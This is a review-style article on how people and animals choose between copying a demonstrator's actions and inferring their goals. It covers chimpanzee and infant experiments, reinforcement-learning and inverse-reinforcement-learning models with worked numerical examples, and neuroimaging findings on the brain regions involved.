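# How people choose between copying actions and inferring goals when they learn by watching

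## Copying an action and inferring a goal

Observational learning is learning what to do by watching someone else act. People pick up card games this way by watching the other players, and many other animals learn by watching too. It spares the learner some of the effort and danger of trial and error. An observer watches a demonstrator act and later has to make a choice. The observer can imitate the demonstrator by repeating their choice, or emulate them by working out what they want and choosing whatever best achieves it.

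Gonzalez and Chang, in *Arbitrating Computational Models of Observational Learning*, illustrate the difference with a traveller ordering food from a menu in a foreign language. Suppose the dishes are displayed behind glass, and the customer ahead, who is carrying a small child, orders plain rice porridge. A traveller who copies her gets a meal, but perhaps not an enjoyable one. A traveller who guesses that she wanted something mild for the child, and who likes spicy food, points at the dish with chillies. If the porridge runs out, the first traveller has no order to copy, but someone who has guessed the customer's purpose and shares it can look for the next mildest dish.

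### What each strategy needs

Imitation is the least demanding strategy for the observer. *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty, 2019 preprint of a 2020 *Neuron* paper) describes it as repeating the actions that the other person performed most often in the recent past. The observer has to see and remember those actions, but doesn't need to know why the demonstrator chose them. In this line of research, observers copy choices, such as which slot machine to play. Whether they also copy hand movements is a separate question, and *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* describes experiments that never showed the demonstrator's movements.

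Like copying, emulation requires seeing the demonstrator's choices, but the observer must also know something about what the options lead to. Emulation also assumes that the choices serve a goal, since an observer can't learn what is worth having from random choices. However, it works with a wider range of demonstrators. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, point out that copying works well when the observer and demonstrator have similar preferences, while an observer who infers the reasons behind the choices can also learn from someone with very different tastes.

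In vicarious reward learning, people learn from rewards they see someone else receive as if the rewards were their own. At the food counter, the traveller would watch the customer's face after the first spoonful. This strategy requires no theory about the customer's purpose, but as Collette and colleagues note, it fails when the observer can see only the choice and not its outcome.

What observers can see affects what they choose. Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, asked 21 people to choose between two abstract pictures, one of which led to a good outcome 80% of the time and the other 20%. Before choosing, participants could watch another player face the same pair. When they saw only the other player's choices, they picked the same picture as that player on 66.4% of trials. When they also saw the outcomes, the figure fell to 41.1%, and they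 chose the better picture more often. Matching choices could reflect either copying or inference, though, because a participant who reasoned that the other player was after the better picture would also have chosen the same one.

### Puzzle boxes and a lamp

The terms come from research on animals and children. In 1987 Michael Tomasello and colleagues studied chimpanzees that watched a demonstrator rake in food. They proposed that an onlooker might learn what a tool can do without learning how the demonstrator handled it, which Tomasello called emulation in 1990. For years researchers tended to ask whether a species was capable of imitation or emulation. In *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, Horner and Whiten (2005) asked instead whether the same animal would switch between them depending on how much of a task's workings it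 could see.

The researchers built two puzzle boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. A human demonstrator removed a bolt on top of the box and pushed a tool into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier and had no effect. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull food out of a tube. With the transparent box, an onlooker could see that the actions at the top were useless. The tube was opaque in both boxes, so the animals could not see the food and aim for it.

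Twelve chimpanzees aged two to six, at a sanctuary in Uganda, watched three demonstrations with either an opaque or a transparent box before their first attempt, and one more before each of the next two. They then repeated the routine with the other box. Horner and Whiten measured the share of each animal's tool insertions that went into the useless top hole. The six chimpanzees that began with the opaque box made a median of 59% of their insertions there, then 6% with the transparent box. The six that began with the transparent box made a median of 0% there, then 8% with the opaque box, which was not a significant change. This second group had apparently learned that the top hole did not matter and applied that knowledge to the opaque box. In two further tests, the same twelve animals usually chose a rake that could reach the food over one that could not (a median of 80% correct), and usually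 avoided a rake whose path a clear barrier blocked (75%). Both results support the idea that the chimpanzees understood what they saw inside the transparent box.

Sixteen children aged three and four were given the same boxes, with a sticker as the prize. In a pilot study, children had said they thought the game was about copying, so in the main study the experimenter told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker and left the room during each attempt. The children still copied the useless step with both boxes. Those who started with the opaque box made 71% of their insertions into the top hole, then 80% with the transparent box. Those who started with the transparent box made 75% of their insertions there, then 80% with the opaque box. Neither change was significant.

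With six animals in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the drop from 59% to 6% is large, and it shows that one group of animals used both strategies as the available information changed. The children's behaviour is harder to explain. Horner and Whiten doubt that the children misunderstood the box, since other studies had found that children of this age can pick out irrelevant actions. They suggest that children attend more to what people do, and may have taken the whole demonstration as deliberate. Froese and Leavens (2014), in *The direct perception hypothesis*, review later work on this habit, called over-imitation. Children may describe a useless action as silly and still copy it, even after being told not to, and some explain that they "had to do it how they showed me". Froese and Leavens think children learn social conventions this way, since a newcomer cannot work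 out the reasons for a convention from the action alone. If they are right, learners can have a reason to copy an action even when they are able to infer its goal.

Gergely and colleagues (2002) argued that even infants are selective about what they copy. In an earlier experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light-box by leaning forward and touching it with her forehead, and a week later two-thirds of them did the same. Gergely and colleagues repeated this with 13 infants and added a second group of 14, who saw the adult use her head while holding a blanket around herself with both hands, as if cold. When the adult's hands were free, 69% of the infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when her hands were occupied. All the infants in both groups also touched the light-box with their hands. The researchers suggested that infants who saw the adult ignore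 her free hands inferred that she had a reason to use her head, and so tried it themselves. They thought the other infants saw that she had no choice, and had no reason to copy her because their own hands were free.

That explanation is now in doubt. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports the same contrast, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when the adult's hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. But when another group went through a familiarization phase first, 11 of 15 infants copied the head touch even though the adult's hands were occupied. This fits a simpler account in which an odd-looking adult in a blanket distracts infants from what she does with her head. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* found no significant difference, with 10 of 20 infants copying when the adult's hands were covered and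 4 of 10 when they were visible. The lamp experiment is therefore weak evidence that infants reason about why an adult acts. It does raise a problem for anyone who studies imitation, since an observer may copy an action *because* of an inference about the demonstrator's reasons.

### The meanings of "emulation"

Researchers have used "emulation" for quite different abilities. Subiaul (2016), in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, lists copying the end result of an action, copying the movements of the objects involved, and copying the demonstrator's intention. *Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* adds learning what objects can do. It also separates "result emulation", where the observer brings about the same outcome, from "goal emulation", where the observer attributes a goal to the demonstrator and finds its own way to achieve it. If a demonstrator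 struggles with a jar lid and gives up, for example, the observer has no result to reproduce but can still infer the goal. According to Froese and Leavens, the original concept did not involve understanding goals, and researchers began to discuss goal emulation because of evidence that 18-month-olds complete an adult's failed attempts.

Horner and Whiten use "emulation" to mean reproducing results. Their chimpanzees could have skipped the useless step by understanding the box, without thinking about the demonstrator's mind. Morishita and Suzuki (2026) give the term a third meaning in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*. They use it for learning from the rewards that other people receive, and reserve "higher-order emulation" for learning about other people's goals.

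From here on, emulation means inferring the demonstrator's goal and then choosing whatever best achieves it. Morishita and Suzuki use the term for vicarious reward learning.

### Learning from errors and reasoning backwards

Reinforcement learning is the standard mathematical account of learning by trial and error. A learner keeps an estimate of how good each option is and corrects it after every outcome. The correction depends on the prediction error, which is the outcome minus the learner's expectation:

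new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one outcome moves the estimate. If the learning rate is 0.2, a diner who rated a dish at 0.5 and then has a meal worth 1 raises the rating to 0.6. With small changes, the formula also covers learning by watching. If the outcome is a reward that someone else receives, the result is vicarious reward learning. If the demonstrator's choice replaces the outcome, the error becomes an action prediction error, the gap between the demonstrator's actual choice and the one the observer expected.

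In emulation, the observer has to infer the rewards or goals behind the actions they see. Inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Collette and colleagues trace to artificial intelligence research around 2000, describes this problem. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the learner experiences rewards and has to find the actions that produce them. The inference is difficult because several goals usually fit the same choice. For example, someone who chose a mild porridge may have wanted mild food, or may have chosen it because it was cheap.

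Bayesian updating is a rule for revising beliefs in this situation. The observer gives each possible goal a probability, multiplies it by how likely the observed choice would be under that goal, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Say the traveller starts out thinking it equally likely that the customer wants mild food or cheap food. Someone who wants mild food would order the porridge nine times in ten, and someone who wants cheap food three times in ten. The probability that she wants mild food then rises from 0.5 to

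(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty remains. Its formula is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. It is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when one is certain. The traveller's entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.81 bits. The related Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an observation has shifted the beliefs, and here it is about 0.19 bits. An order that was equally likely under both goals would not have shifted them.

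### What a brain scan can show

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygenation, which lag the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. In model-based fMRI, researchers fit a model to people's choices, use the model to compute a quantity such as a prediction error for every trial, and look for brain areas where the signal rises and falls with that quantity. Using this method, Burke and colleagues found that activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex tracked errors in predicting the other player's choice, while activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked errors in predicting that player's outcome.

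A result of this kind shows that a region's activity varies with the quantity, but not that the region computes the quantity or that behaviour depends on it. It also does not prove the model right, since any rival model whose quantities rise and fall at the same moments will match the same activity. Evidence about causes has to come from interventions. Morishita and Suzuki describe one in which magnetic stimulation of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex changed how much people's copying depended on how predictable the other person was. Missing signals are also hard to interpret, because many real effects go undetected in small studies. Gonzalez and Chang cite an estimate that puts the power of typical neuroimaging studies, their chance of detecting a real effect, at roughly 8%.

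The same few brain regions recur throughout this research. *Social learning in humans and other animals* (Gariépy, Watson and colleagues, 2014) reviews what many of them do in social learning.

| Region | Location | Usual associations |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC) | Upper inner surface of the frontal lobes | Inferring what others think and intend; cognitive control |
| Temporoparietal junction (TPJ) | Where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, above and behind the ear | Inferring intentions; attention |
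| Posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS) | A groove along the side of the temporal lobe, next to the TPJ | Learning about other people's behaviour |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | Upper outer surface of the frontal lobe | Planning; action prediction errors |
| Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex (vlPFC) | Lower outer surface of the frontal lobe | Weighing one way of learning against another |
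| Inferior frontal gyrus (IFG) | The lowest fold of that outer surface, overlapping the vlPFC | Attention and executive control |
| Frontopolar cortex (FPC) | The front tip of the frontal lobe | Comparing the reliability of learning systems |
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) and medial orbitofrontal cortex (mOFC) | Lower inner surface of the frontal lobes, above the eyes | The value of options and rewards |
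| Anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) | Inner surface of the frontal lobes, around the front of the fibres joining the hemispheres | Monitoring errors; rewards to others |
| Anterior insula | Inside the fold between the frontal and temporal lobes | Attention; surprising or important events |
| Pre-supplementary motor area (preSMA) | Inner surface of the frontal lobes, in front of the motor areas | Preparing actions |
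| Premotor and inferior parietal cortex | In front of the main motor strip; lower part of the parietal lobe | Both performing and observing actions |
| Striatum | Deep beneath the cortex | Reward prediction errors |

These associations are loose. The TPJ is involved in attention as well as in thinking about other minds, so activity there alone cannot prove that an observer has inferred a goal.

### Which strategy governs a choice

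Chimpanzees can either copy a method or go straight for its result, and people have at least as wide a range of strategies. Charpentier and colleagues consider two ways a person might combine imitation and emulation. Each strategy could have a fixed share of control over behaviour. Or the brain could arbitrate, shifting control from moment to moment towards whichever strategy suits the situation, as other researchers had proposed for habits and planning. To tell these apart, they needed a task where copying and goal inference lead to different choices and the experimenter can make either one harder. They built one with slot machines and coloured tokens, and used it to study what determines whether an observer copies or infers on a given trial.

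## How copying can be computed

To distinguish copying from goal inference on each trial, researchers need a model of each that predicts the observer's next choice. A copying model needs a record of the demonstrator's choices and a rule that turns the record into a prediction. Charpentier and colleagues tested a rule that keeps a running score for every option, and a simpler one that keeps only the demonstrator's latest choice.

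### Learned copying

In the learning version, every option starts with a value of 0. When the demonstrator picks one option over another, the value of the chosen option moves toward 1 and the value of the unchosen option moves toward −1:

new value of chosen option = old value + α × (1 − old value)

new value of unchosen option = old value + α × (−1 − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, and the bracket in the first line is the action prediction error, which shrinks as the demonstrator's choice becomes more expected. A softmax rule then turns the difference between two values into a probability:

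probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

The number β sets how closely the observer's choices follow the values. When β is zero, the observer chooses at random, and when it is high, the observer almost always takes the option with the higher value.

Suppose that α is 0.2 and β is 3, and that the observer watches the demonstrator choose A, then A again, then B.

| Demonstrator's choice | Action prediction error | Value of A | Value of B | Chance that the observer picks A |
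|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| A | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 77% |
| A | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 | 0.36 | −0.36 | 90% |
| B | 1 − (−0.36) = 1.36 | 0.088 | −0.088 | 63% |

The switch to B produces the largest error and removes most of A's lead, but the observer still favors A. The values reflect only the demonstrator's choices, so a score of 0.36 doesn't show how much reward A gives or why anyone would want it.

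Charpentier and colleagues also tried a learning rate that rises after surprising choices. Without goal inference, this version predicted slightly fewer of people's choices correctly than a fixed rate did (70.5% against 71.3% in the first group of participants, and 69.8% against 71.6% in the second).

### One-step copying

One-step copying omits the running score. The observer repeats whichever of the two available options the demonstrator chose more recently. In the softmax rule, the difference between the values becomes 1 if the more recent choice was A, −1 if it was B, and 0 if the demonstrator has never chosen either.

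The two versions make different predictions after the sequence A, A, B. With the same β of 3, a one-step copier picks B 95% of the time, while the learned copier in the table picks A 63% of the time. At learning rates above about 0.38, the single choice of B outweighs the two earlier choices of A, so both versions favour B. At a learning rate of 1, the learned values depend only on the last choice between A and B.

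The better version for the observer depends on why the demonstrator switched to B. If B was a slip, the running score makes the observer less likely to copy it, whereas a strict one-step copier of someone who errs one time in five will also err one time in five. If the demonstrator now wants something new, the running score makes the observer slower to adapt. After a long run of A, an observer with a learning rate of 0.2 has to see B four times before preferring it, while a one-step copier has to see it only once.

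One-step copying still takes some memory. If the demonstrator chose A and then C, and the observer now faces A and B, C is not an option, so the observer has to remember the earlier choice of A. In the token task, Charpentier and colleagues found that one-step copying fitted people's behaviour better than the running score.

### Evidence that people learn from choices

A decade earlier, Burke and colleagues had proposed that people copy by correcting errors in their predictions of another person's choices. Burke et al., in *Supporting Information*, the supplement to that paper, give a rule that changes the probability of a choice directly:

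new probability of choosing A = old probability + κ × (1 − old probability)

The imitation factor, κ, works like a learning rate. On the first trial the observer has no preference, so the probability of choosing A is 0.5, and seeing the other player choose A produces an error of 0.5. If κ is 0.4, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.7. The observer then chooses, sees the outcome, and updates the value of the chosen picture in the usual way. The rule has no separate model of the other player, so the observer expects the other player to choose what the observer would have chosen.

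Burke and colleagues ran trials in which participants saw the other player's choices and outcomes, only the choices, or neither. A computer generated the other player's choices, but participants believed they were watching a person they had met in the waiting room. The pictures changed sides at random between the other player's turn and the participant's, so repeating a choice did not mean repeating a hand movement. Participants chose the better picture more often when they could see the other player's choices than when they learned alone.

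The dorsolateral prefrontal signal for action prediction errors occurred when the other player's choice appeared on the screen. Burke and colleagues found no such signal in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, even at a lenient threshold. Activity there tracked errors in predicting the participants' own rewards. It responded the opposite way to the other player's rewards, increasing when they were worse than expected. When the researchers recalculated the errors for participants' own rewards as if participants had ignored the other player's choices, the errors no longer matched striatal activity. This suggests that watching the choices had changed what participants expected to earn themselves.

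The evidence for separating action errors from observed-reward errors has weaknesses. Burke and colleagues looked for action errors on trials that hid the other player's outcomes and for observed-reward errors on trials that showed them, so they did not compare the two signals on the same trials. Both signals passed statistical tests restricted to part of the brain, but the ventromedial signal for observed rewards was much weaker. The action error was also unsigned, so it measured only how surprising a choice was. Burke and colleagues compare it to models in which surprise drives attention, and a region that responds to surprise in general could produce the same result.

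A popular theory holds that copying a bodily movement depends on mirror neurons, cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing it. The evidence for such dedicated machinery is mixed. In *Are there dedicated neural mechanisms for imitation?*, Renner, Xie and colleagues (2023) scanned 19 people as they reproduced sequences they had learned from a filmed hand, from moving frames with no hand, or from written words. The frontal and parietal regions that the theory links to imitation were no more active after the filmed hand than after the frames or words.

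In *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning*, Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024) tested for a causal role by disrupting brain activity. On each of two visits, 30 people received 40 seconds of magnetic pulses, which can make the tissue beneath less excitable for about an hour. The pulses targeted the back of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, at its border with the pre-supplementary motor area, on one visit and a control site at the top of the head on the other. Participants then watched demonstrators choose between two pictures that paid out 70% and 30% of the time. Good demonstrators picked the better picture on 70–90% of trials, and bad ones chose at random. Participants never saw what their own choices earned, so they could learn only by watching.

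After prefrontal stimulation, participants chose the better picture less often when they had seen only a good demonstrator's choices. They also became worse at predicting that demonstrator. Kang and colleagues found no significant effect on learning from observed rewards, or from participants' own rewards in a separate condition. They conclude that the region matters specifically for learning from actions. The evidence for that specificity is weak, because there was no significant interaction between the stimulation site and what participants could see when all the observation conditions were analyzed together.

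The model that best described these choices ties the learning rate to the demonstrator's predictability, which Kang and colleagues compute as 1 minus the entropy of the demonstrator's expected choice, updated over trials. Observers therefore learn faster from someone whose choices they can predict. A model in which people simply repeated each choice fitted worse than most of the alternatives. Kang and colleagues kept the better picture the same for a whole block of 11 trials, and even their good demonstrators sometimes chose wrongly, so averaging over several choices was more useful than copying the latest one. One-step copying succeeded in the token task, where the demonstrator never made a mistake but had a goal that kept changing, which made the latest choice the most informative. People may well adjust how far back they look, though neither experiment varied this directly.

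### Where imitation acts

Seeing another person choose A could affect an observer's decision-making at several points. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, by Anis Najar and colleagues, compares three accounts of where this effect occurs.

In *decision biasing*, seeing a choice influences the observer's next decision without changing the observer's own values. Its basic version uses the same formula as Burke and colleagues. In *model-based imitation*, the observer builds a separate estimate of what the demonstrator values, and this estimate influences the decision. Despite its name, this is a simple form of emulation. In *value shaping*, the observer treats the demonstrator's choice as a small reward and raises their own value for that option. The best-fitting version of value shaping has the same two equations as learned copying, but the observer's own rewards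 also update the same values, so a high value for A could come from having won with A or from having watched someone else pick it.

Decision biasing and value shaping differ in how long a demonstration's effect lasts. If an observer who is indifferent between A and B sees one choice of A, decision biasing tilts only the observer's next decision toward A, while value shaping raises A's value until new evidence changes it. Earlier experiments strictly alternated one demonstration with one choice by the observer, which made this difference hard to see. Najar and colleagues mixed demonstrations and choices irregularly, with up to seven demonstrations in a row.

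Participants chose between two symbols, and each choice won or lost them a point. The better symbol won 70% of the time in the first experiment (24 people) and 60% in the second (44 people). Participants saw their own results but only the choices of the other player, whom they believed to be the person tested alongside them. A computer made those choices, picking the better symbol 80% of the time as a skilled demonstrator and 20% of the time as an unskilled one. Everyone in the first experiment saw both demonstrators, while each person in the second saw only one. The researchers then reanalysed a published experiment with 302 people, in which the chances of winning drifted and the demonstrations were recordings of real players.

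With skilled demonstrators, value shaping was the best account for an estimated 90% of participants in the first experiment and practically all in the second. In the large dataset, its share was 53% in a comparison of four models. With unskilled demonstrators, a model that left out the demonstrations' influence fit best. People also gave more weight to their own results than to the demonstrator's choices, even though skilled demonstrators outperformed them.

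The result counts most heavily against decision biasing. Simulations of it predicted that copying would weaken between an observer's first and second choice after a demonstration, but people's copying did not weaken. An improved version with a short memory also failed to reproduce this. Model-based imitation and value shaping both predicted the lasting effect, though value shaping came closer to the observed numbers. Inferring goals was also of little use in this task because the symbols were abstract and paid the same for both players, so knowing what the demonstrator preferred added almost nothing to knowing what they had picked. Najar and colleagues suggest that people may switch to inferring goals when demonstrations are their only source of information, as they are in the token task. They add that a task with single, separate choices cannot distinguish a change in an option's value from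 a lasting change in the tendency to choose it.

### When copying fails

Copying works when the demonstrator chooses well by the observer's standards, the observer faces the same options, and nothing has changed since the last demonstration. It becomes unreliable when the copied option is unavailable. Suppose there are three slot machines, one of which is always out of order and keeps its old value until it works again. The demonstrator picks A over B three times and A over C once. When A breaks down, a one-step copier picks at random because it has never seen anyone choose B or C. A learned copier with a learning rate of 0.2 has a value of −0.49 for B and −0.20 for C, so it prefers C. But the demonstrator never chose between B and C, and B scores lower only because it was on offer more often when the demonstrator picked A.

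A demonstrator who wants something different from the observer misleads a copier more consistently, because each choice shifts the observer's values toward the wrong option. Najar and colleagues' unskilled demonstrators, who reliably favoured the worse symbol, look much the same to an observer. In the second experiment, people chose correctly about 5 percentage points more often when they watched a skilled player than when they chose alone, and about 4 points less often when they watched an unskilled one. Observers had learned to discount the unskilled player's choices, but not completely.

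Najar and colleagues propose that observers compare the demonstrator's choices with their own experience. In their extended model, the imitation rate starts at 0, rises when the demonstrator picks the option that the observer already considers better, and falls when the demonstrator picks the other. This model described most participants in the first two experiments better than one with a fixed rate did. However, in the large dataset, where skilled and unskilled players were closer in ability, people imitated the skilled one more only if they had been told the players' scores on an intelligence test. An observer with no results of their own also cannot make the comparison. The predictability that Kang and colleagues describe does not require such results, but it would not protect an observer from a consistent demonstrator with different aims, because someone who picks the worse option 80%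 of the time is as predictable as someone who picks the better one 80% of the time.

One-step copying should do best when the demonstrator's goal has recently changed, but it can fail even then. Suppose the demonstrator chose A under the old goal, then chose B over C under a new one, and the observer must now choose between A and C. Because B isn't an option, a one-step copier repeats the demonstrator's most recent choice that is still available, which is A, even though the demonstrator may no longer endorse it.

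### Whether copying passes on only shallow knowledge

Despite these failures, copying may give learners some understanding as well as answers. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulate learners that acquire expert-like knowledge without ever inferring what the expert wants or believes.

The learners searched for rewards in a maze of 100 squares, with a new maze built for each run from four walled sections. Each section had one special square, worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points, and a learner lost a point for each step that earned nothing. Each learner had 20 attempts of up to 40 moves. During the first ten attempts, it could observe an expert that had practised in the same maze for 120 attempts. For the last ten, it was alone.

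Half the learners were *model-free*, storing only how good each move had turned out to be from each square. The others were *model-based*, which means they also learned where each move leads and used this to rehearse imagined moves between real ones. Each type came in three versions. The first learned alone. The second, called decision-biasing, mixed its own preferences with a tendency to step toward the expert's position, which is closer to following than to copying. The third, called value-shaping, added a bonus to any move it saw the expert make from a given square.

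With the expert present, every social learner outscored the best solitary one, and the value-shaping learners matched the expert. After the expert left, the model-free follower's score dropped sharply, falling below that of a model-free learner that had never had any help. The follower had learned little about the maze beyond the expert's routes and had no map to help it recover. The model-based follower kept improving and eventually overtook both value-shaping learners.

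Keßler and colleagues found that all the social learners except the model-free follower had values closer to the expert's than solitary learners did. The model-based social learners also had maps more like the expert's, especially near the rewards. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, the model-based learners recovered, and when they moved the starting squares, the model-based social learners stayed ahead of the solitary one.

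Following or imitating the expert took the learners to useful parts of the maze, and they built their maps from what happened to them there, so it would be misleading to say that copying transmitted the map. Copying can lead to rich knowledge if the learner also acts, sees the results and has some way of modelling them. Keßler and colleagues' attempt to tune the social learners supports this reading. When they used an optimiser to maximise the learners' score in the expert's company, the tuning repeatedly produced low learning rates that suppressed individual learning, and the learners did badly once alone. A learner that can copy a good demonstrator gains little immediate benefit from learning anything else, so the researchers had to fix the learning rates at the values that suited solitary learners.

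The simulations have major limitations. The expert and the learners always wanted the same rewards, so demonstrators with different goals were not tested. The walls never moved during a run, though moving them would have been the hardest test of a learned map. The model-free follower also ignored walls when judging its distance from the expert, while the model-based follower used its map, so the two differed in how they followed as well as in how they learned. Keßler and colleagues have not yet tested people. They also included no learner that infers the expert's goals, so their results cannot show how much better such a learner would have done or what it would have required.

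## Inferring hidden rewards from another person's choices

Keßler and colleagues' simulated expert always pursued the same rewards as the learners, so copying it was useful. Collette and colleagues studied a harder case, in which people watch someone whose tastes may be the opposite of their own. Psychologists already had evidence that people infer motives from choices. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had shown that a model of goal inference could accurately predict people's judgments, and other researchers had found that three-year-olds infer other people's preferences and use them to guide their own decisions. Collette and colleagues tested whether adults use such reasoning to learn about their surroundings, and looked for brain activity that corresponds to the steps of this reasoning.

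### Three foods and three slot machines

Fifty people ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs of them. The researchers used each person's ranking to assign two artificial demonstrators, one with very similar tastes and one with opposite tastes. They later excluded seven people because of head movement or technical problems, which left 43.

Inside the scanner, participants saw one demonstrator at a time and first watched him choose between pairs of foods. In a later test, every participant ranked his preferences correctly and knew whether his tastes resembled their own.

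They then watched him play three slot machines. All three dispensed the same three foods, one the demonstrator liked most, one he liked moderately and one he liked least, but each machine had its own fixed probabilities. Neither he nor the participant knew these probabilities at the start. On each trial, the computer offered two machines. Participants watched the demonstrator choose on 100 trials. They knew he would see which food came out, but they never saw it themselves. On another 50 trials they made their own choices, again without seeing the result. At the end, the computer picked one of those choices at random, and the participant received a food from the machine they had chosen. Participants stayed for half an hour afterwards to eat it, so they had a reason to find the machine most likely to dispense something they liked.

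Participants couldn't use vicarious reward learning because the outcomes were hidden. Copying the opposite demonstrator would also have worked badly, since his favourite machine was the one most likely to give them their least favourite food.

The traveller in the food queue had to guess what the customer wanted. These participants already knew what the demonstrator wanted and had to infer what each machine dispensed. In the token task, participants see what the machines dispense but don't know which token the demonstrator wants.

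### From a choice to a belief

Collette and colleagues began with a model of how the demonstrator himself decides. He values a machine by averaging over the foods it might dispense:

value of machine *m* = Σ Δ(*m*, *i*) × *v*(*i*)

Here Δ(*m*, *i*) is his estimate of the probability that machine *m* dispenses food *i*, *v*(*i*) is how much he likes that food, and the sum runs over the three foods. He then chooses between two machines using the softmax rule.

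The demonstrator's beliefs about each machine take the form of a Dirichlet distribution, which works like a set of running counts. If he starts with a count of one for each of the three foods and the machine dispenses pretzels, the pretzel count rises to two, and his estimate of the chance of pretzels rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

An observer can't update these counts directly because the outcomes are hidden. A full Bayesian observer would have to consider every possible sequence of foods from the machines. For each sequence, the observer would work out what the demonstrator would have believed before each choice and how likely he would then have been to make it. With three possible foods per trial, 100 trials allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences. Collette and colleagues judged this calculation intractable and fitted a simpler model to people's choices.

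The simpler model assumes that a chosen machine probably dispenses foods the demonstrator likes, and a rejected machine probably dispenses foods he dislikes. Number the foods from 1 (his favourite) to 3 (his least favourite). When he chooses machine *c* over machine *u*, the observer multiplies the estimated probabilities for *c* by three constants:

Δ(*c*, 1) ← ε₁ × Δ(*c*, 1)  
Δ(*c*, 2) ← ε₂ × Δ(*c*, 2)  
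Δ(*c*, 3) ← ε₃ × Δ(*c*, 3)

The constants lie between 0 and 1. For *u*, the observer applies them in reverse order, so ε₃ multiplies the probability of the demonstrator's favourite food. The observer must then rescale each machine's probabilities to add up to 1, a step left implicit in the published equations. Beliefs about the third machine don't change. The observer then combines the revised probabilities with their *own* food preferences and chooses using the softmax rule.

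Suppose the demonstrator values pretzels at 3, raisins at 2 and chocolate at 1. The observer has the opposite tastes and at first thinks every machine dispenses the three foods equally often. Let the constants be 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. When the demonstrator chooses A over B, the observer's probabilities for A become 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, which rescale to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. Those for B become 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. The demonstrator then chooses A over C, and C over B.

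| Machine | Pretzels | Raisins | Chocolate | Value to the demonstrator | Value to the observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 2.57 | 1.43 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 1.43 | 2.57 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The observer should now pick B, the only machine that the demonstrator never chose.

The simplification has drawbacks. It gives the demonstrator's first choice as much weight as his hundredth, even though he starts out knowing nothing about the machines and choosing at random. It also makes the observer's beliefs about a machine depend only on how many times the demonstrator chose it and how many times he passed it over. A copying model can be based on the same counts, so the two differ mainly in how the observer uses them. Collette and colleagues' approach looks for a set of probabilities that would explain the demonstrator's choices reasonably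 well, and they acknowledge that these may not be the machines' true probabilities.

### Three rival models

The main copying model keeps a running score, as learned copying does, but it starts every machine at 0.5 and changes only the chosen machine's value. Since plain copying would fail with the opposite demonstrator, Collette and colleagues gave the model an inversion parameter, θ, which applies when participants choose for themselves:

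own value = (1 − θ) × copied value + θ × (1 − copied value)

When θ is 0, the participant copies the demonstrator, and when it is 1, the participant prefers whatever the demonstrator avoids. A participant who inverts the demonstrator's choices has to know that the demonstrator's tastes differ from their own, but doesn't need to know what any machine dispenses.

Even with this help, the model is limited because the published equation never lowers a value. With a learning rate of 0.3, a machine the demonstrator has chosen 15 times has a value of 0.998, almost the same as one chosen 50 times. The model can distinguish the machines only if its learning rate is low. The second rival model, copying with counterfactual updates, fixes this by also moving the rejected machine's value toward 0, with a separate learning rate.

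Collette and colleagues also tested a model in which the observer learns how the demonstrator ranks the machines. Three machines can be ranked in six ways. When the demonstrator chooses A over B, the three rankings that place A above B become more probable. The observer then chooses according to the average rank of each machine. This model includes inference about the demonstrator but leaves out the foods, so the observer learns that he prefers A to B without learning why.

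### Why the middle machine matters

An inverting copier and an inferring observer will usually agree on which machine is best and which is worst. In the example above, both would favour B and avoid A, but they can differ over C, the middle machine.

Inversion multiplies the difference between any two machines by the same factor, 1 − 2θ. It can therefore reverse the order of the machines or shrink the gaps between them, but it can't move the middle machine proportionally closer to either of the others. The artificial demonstrators valued the three foods in even steps, and with the probabilities used in the experiment, they chose the middle machine with a frequency about halfway between those of the other two. An observer who copies or inverts those choices should do roughly the same.

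An inferring observer, by contrast, has their own opinion of the middle food. If the observer in the example likes raisins almost as much as chocolate and values them at 2.8 instead of 2, the values of B, C and A become 2.80, 2.32 and 1.66, so C is closer to B. If the observer barely prefers raisins to pretzels and values them at 1.2, the values become 2.34, 1.68 and 1.20, so C is closer to A. The gap between B and A is 1.14 either way. Differences in taste should therefore mainly affect how often people choose the middle machine.

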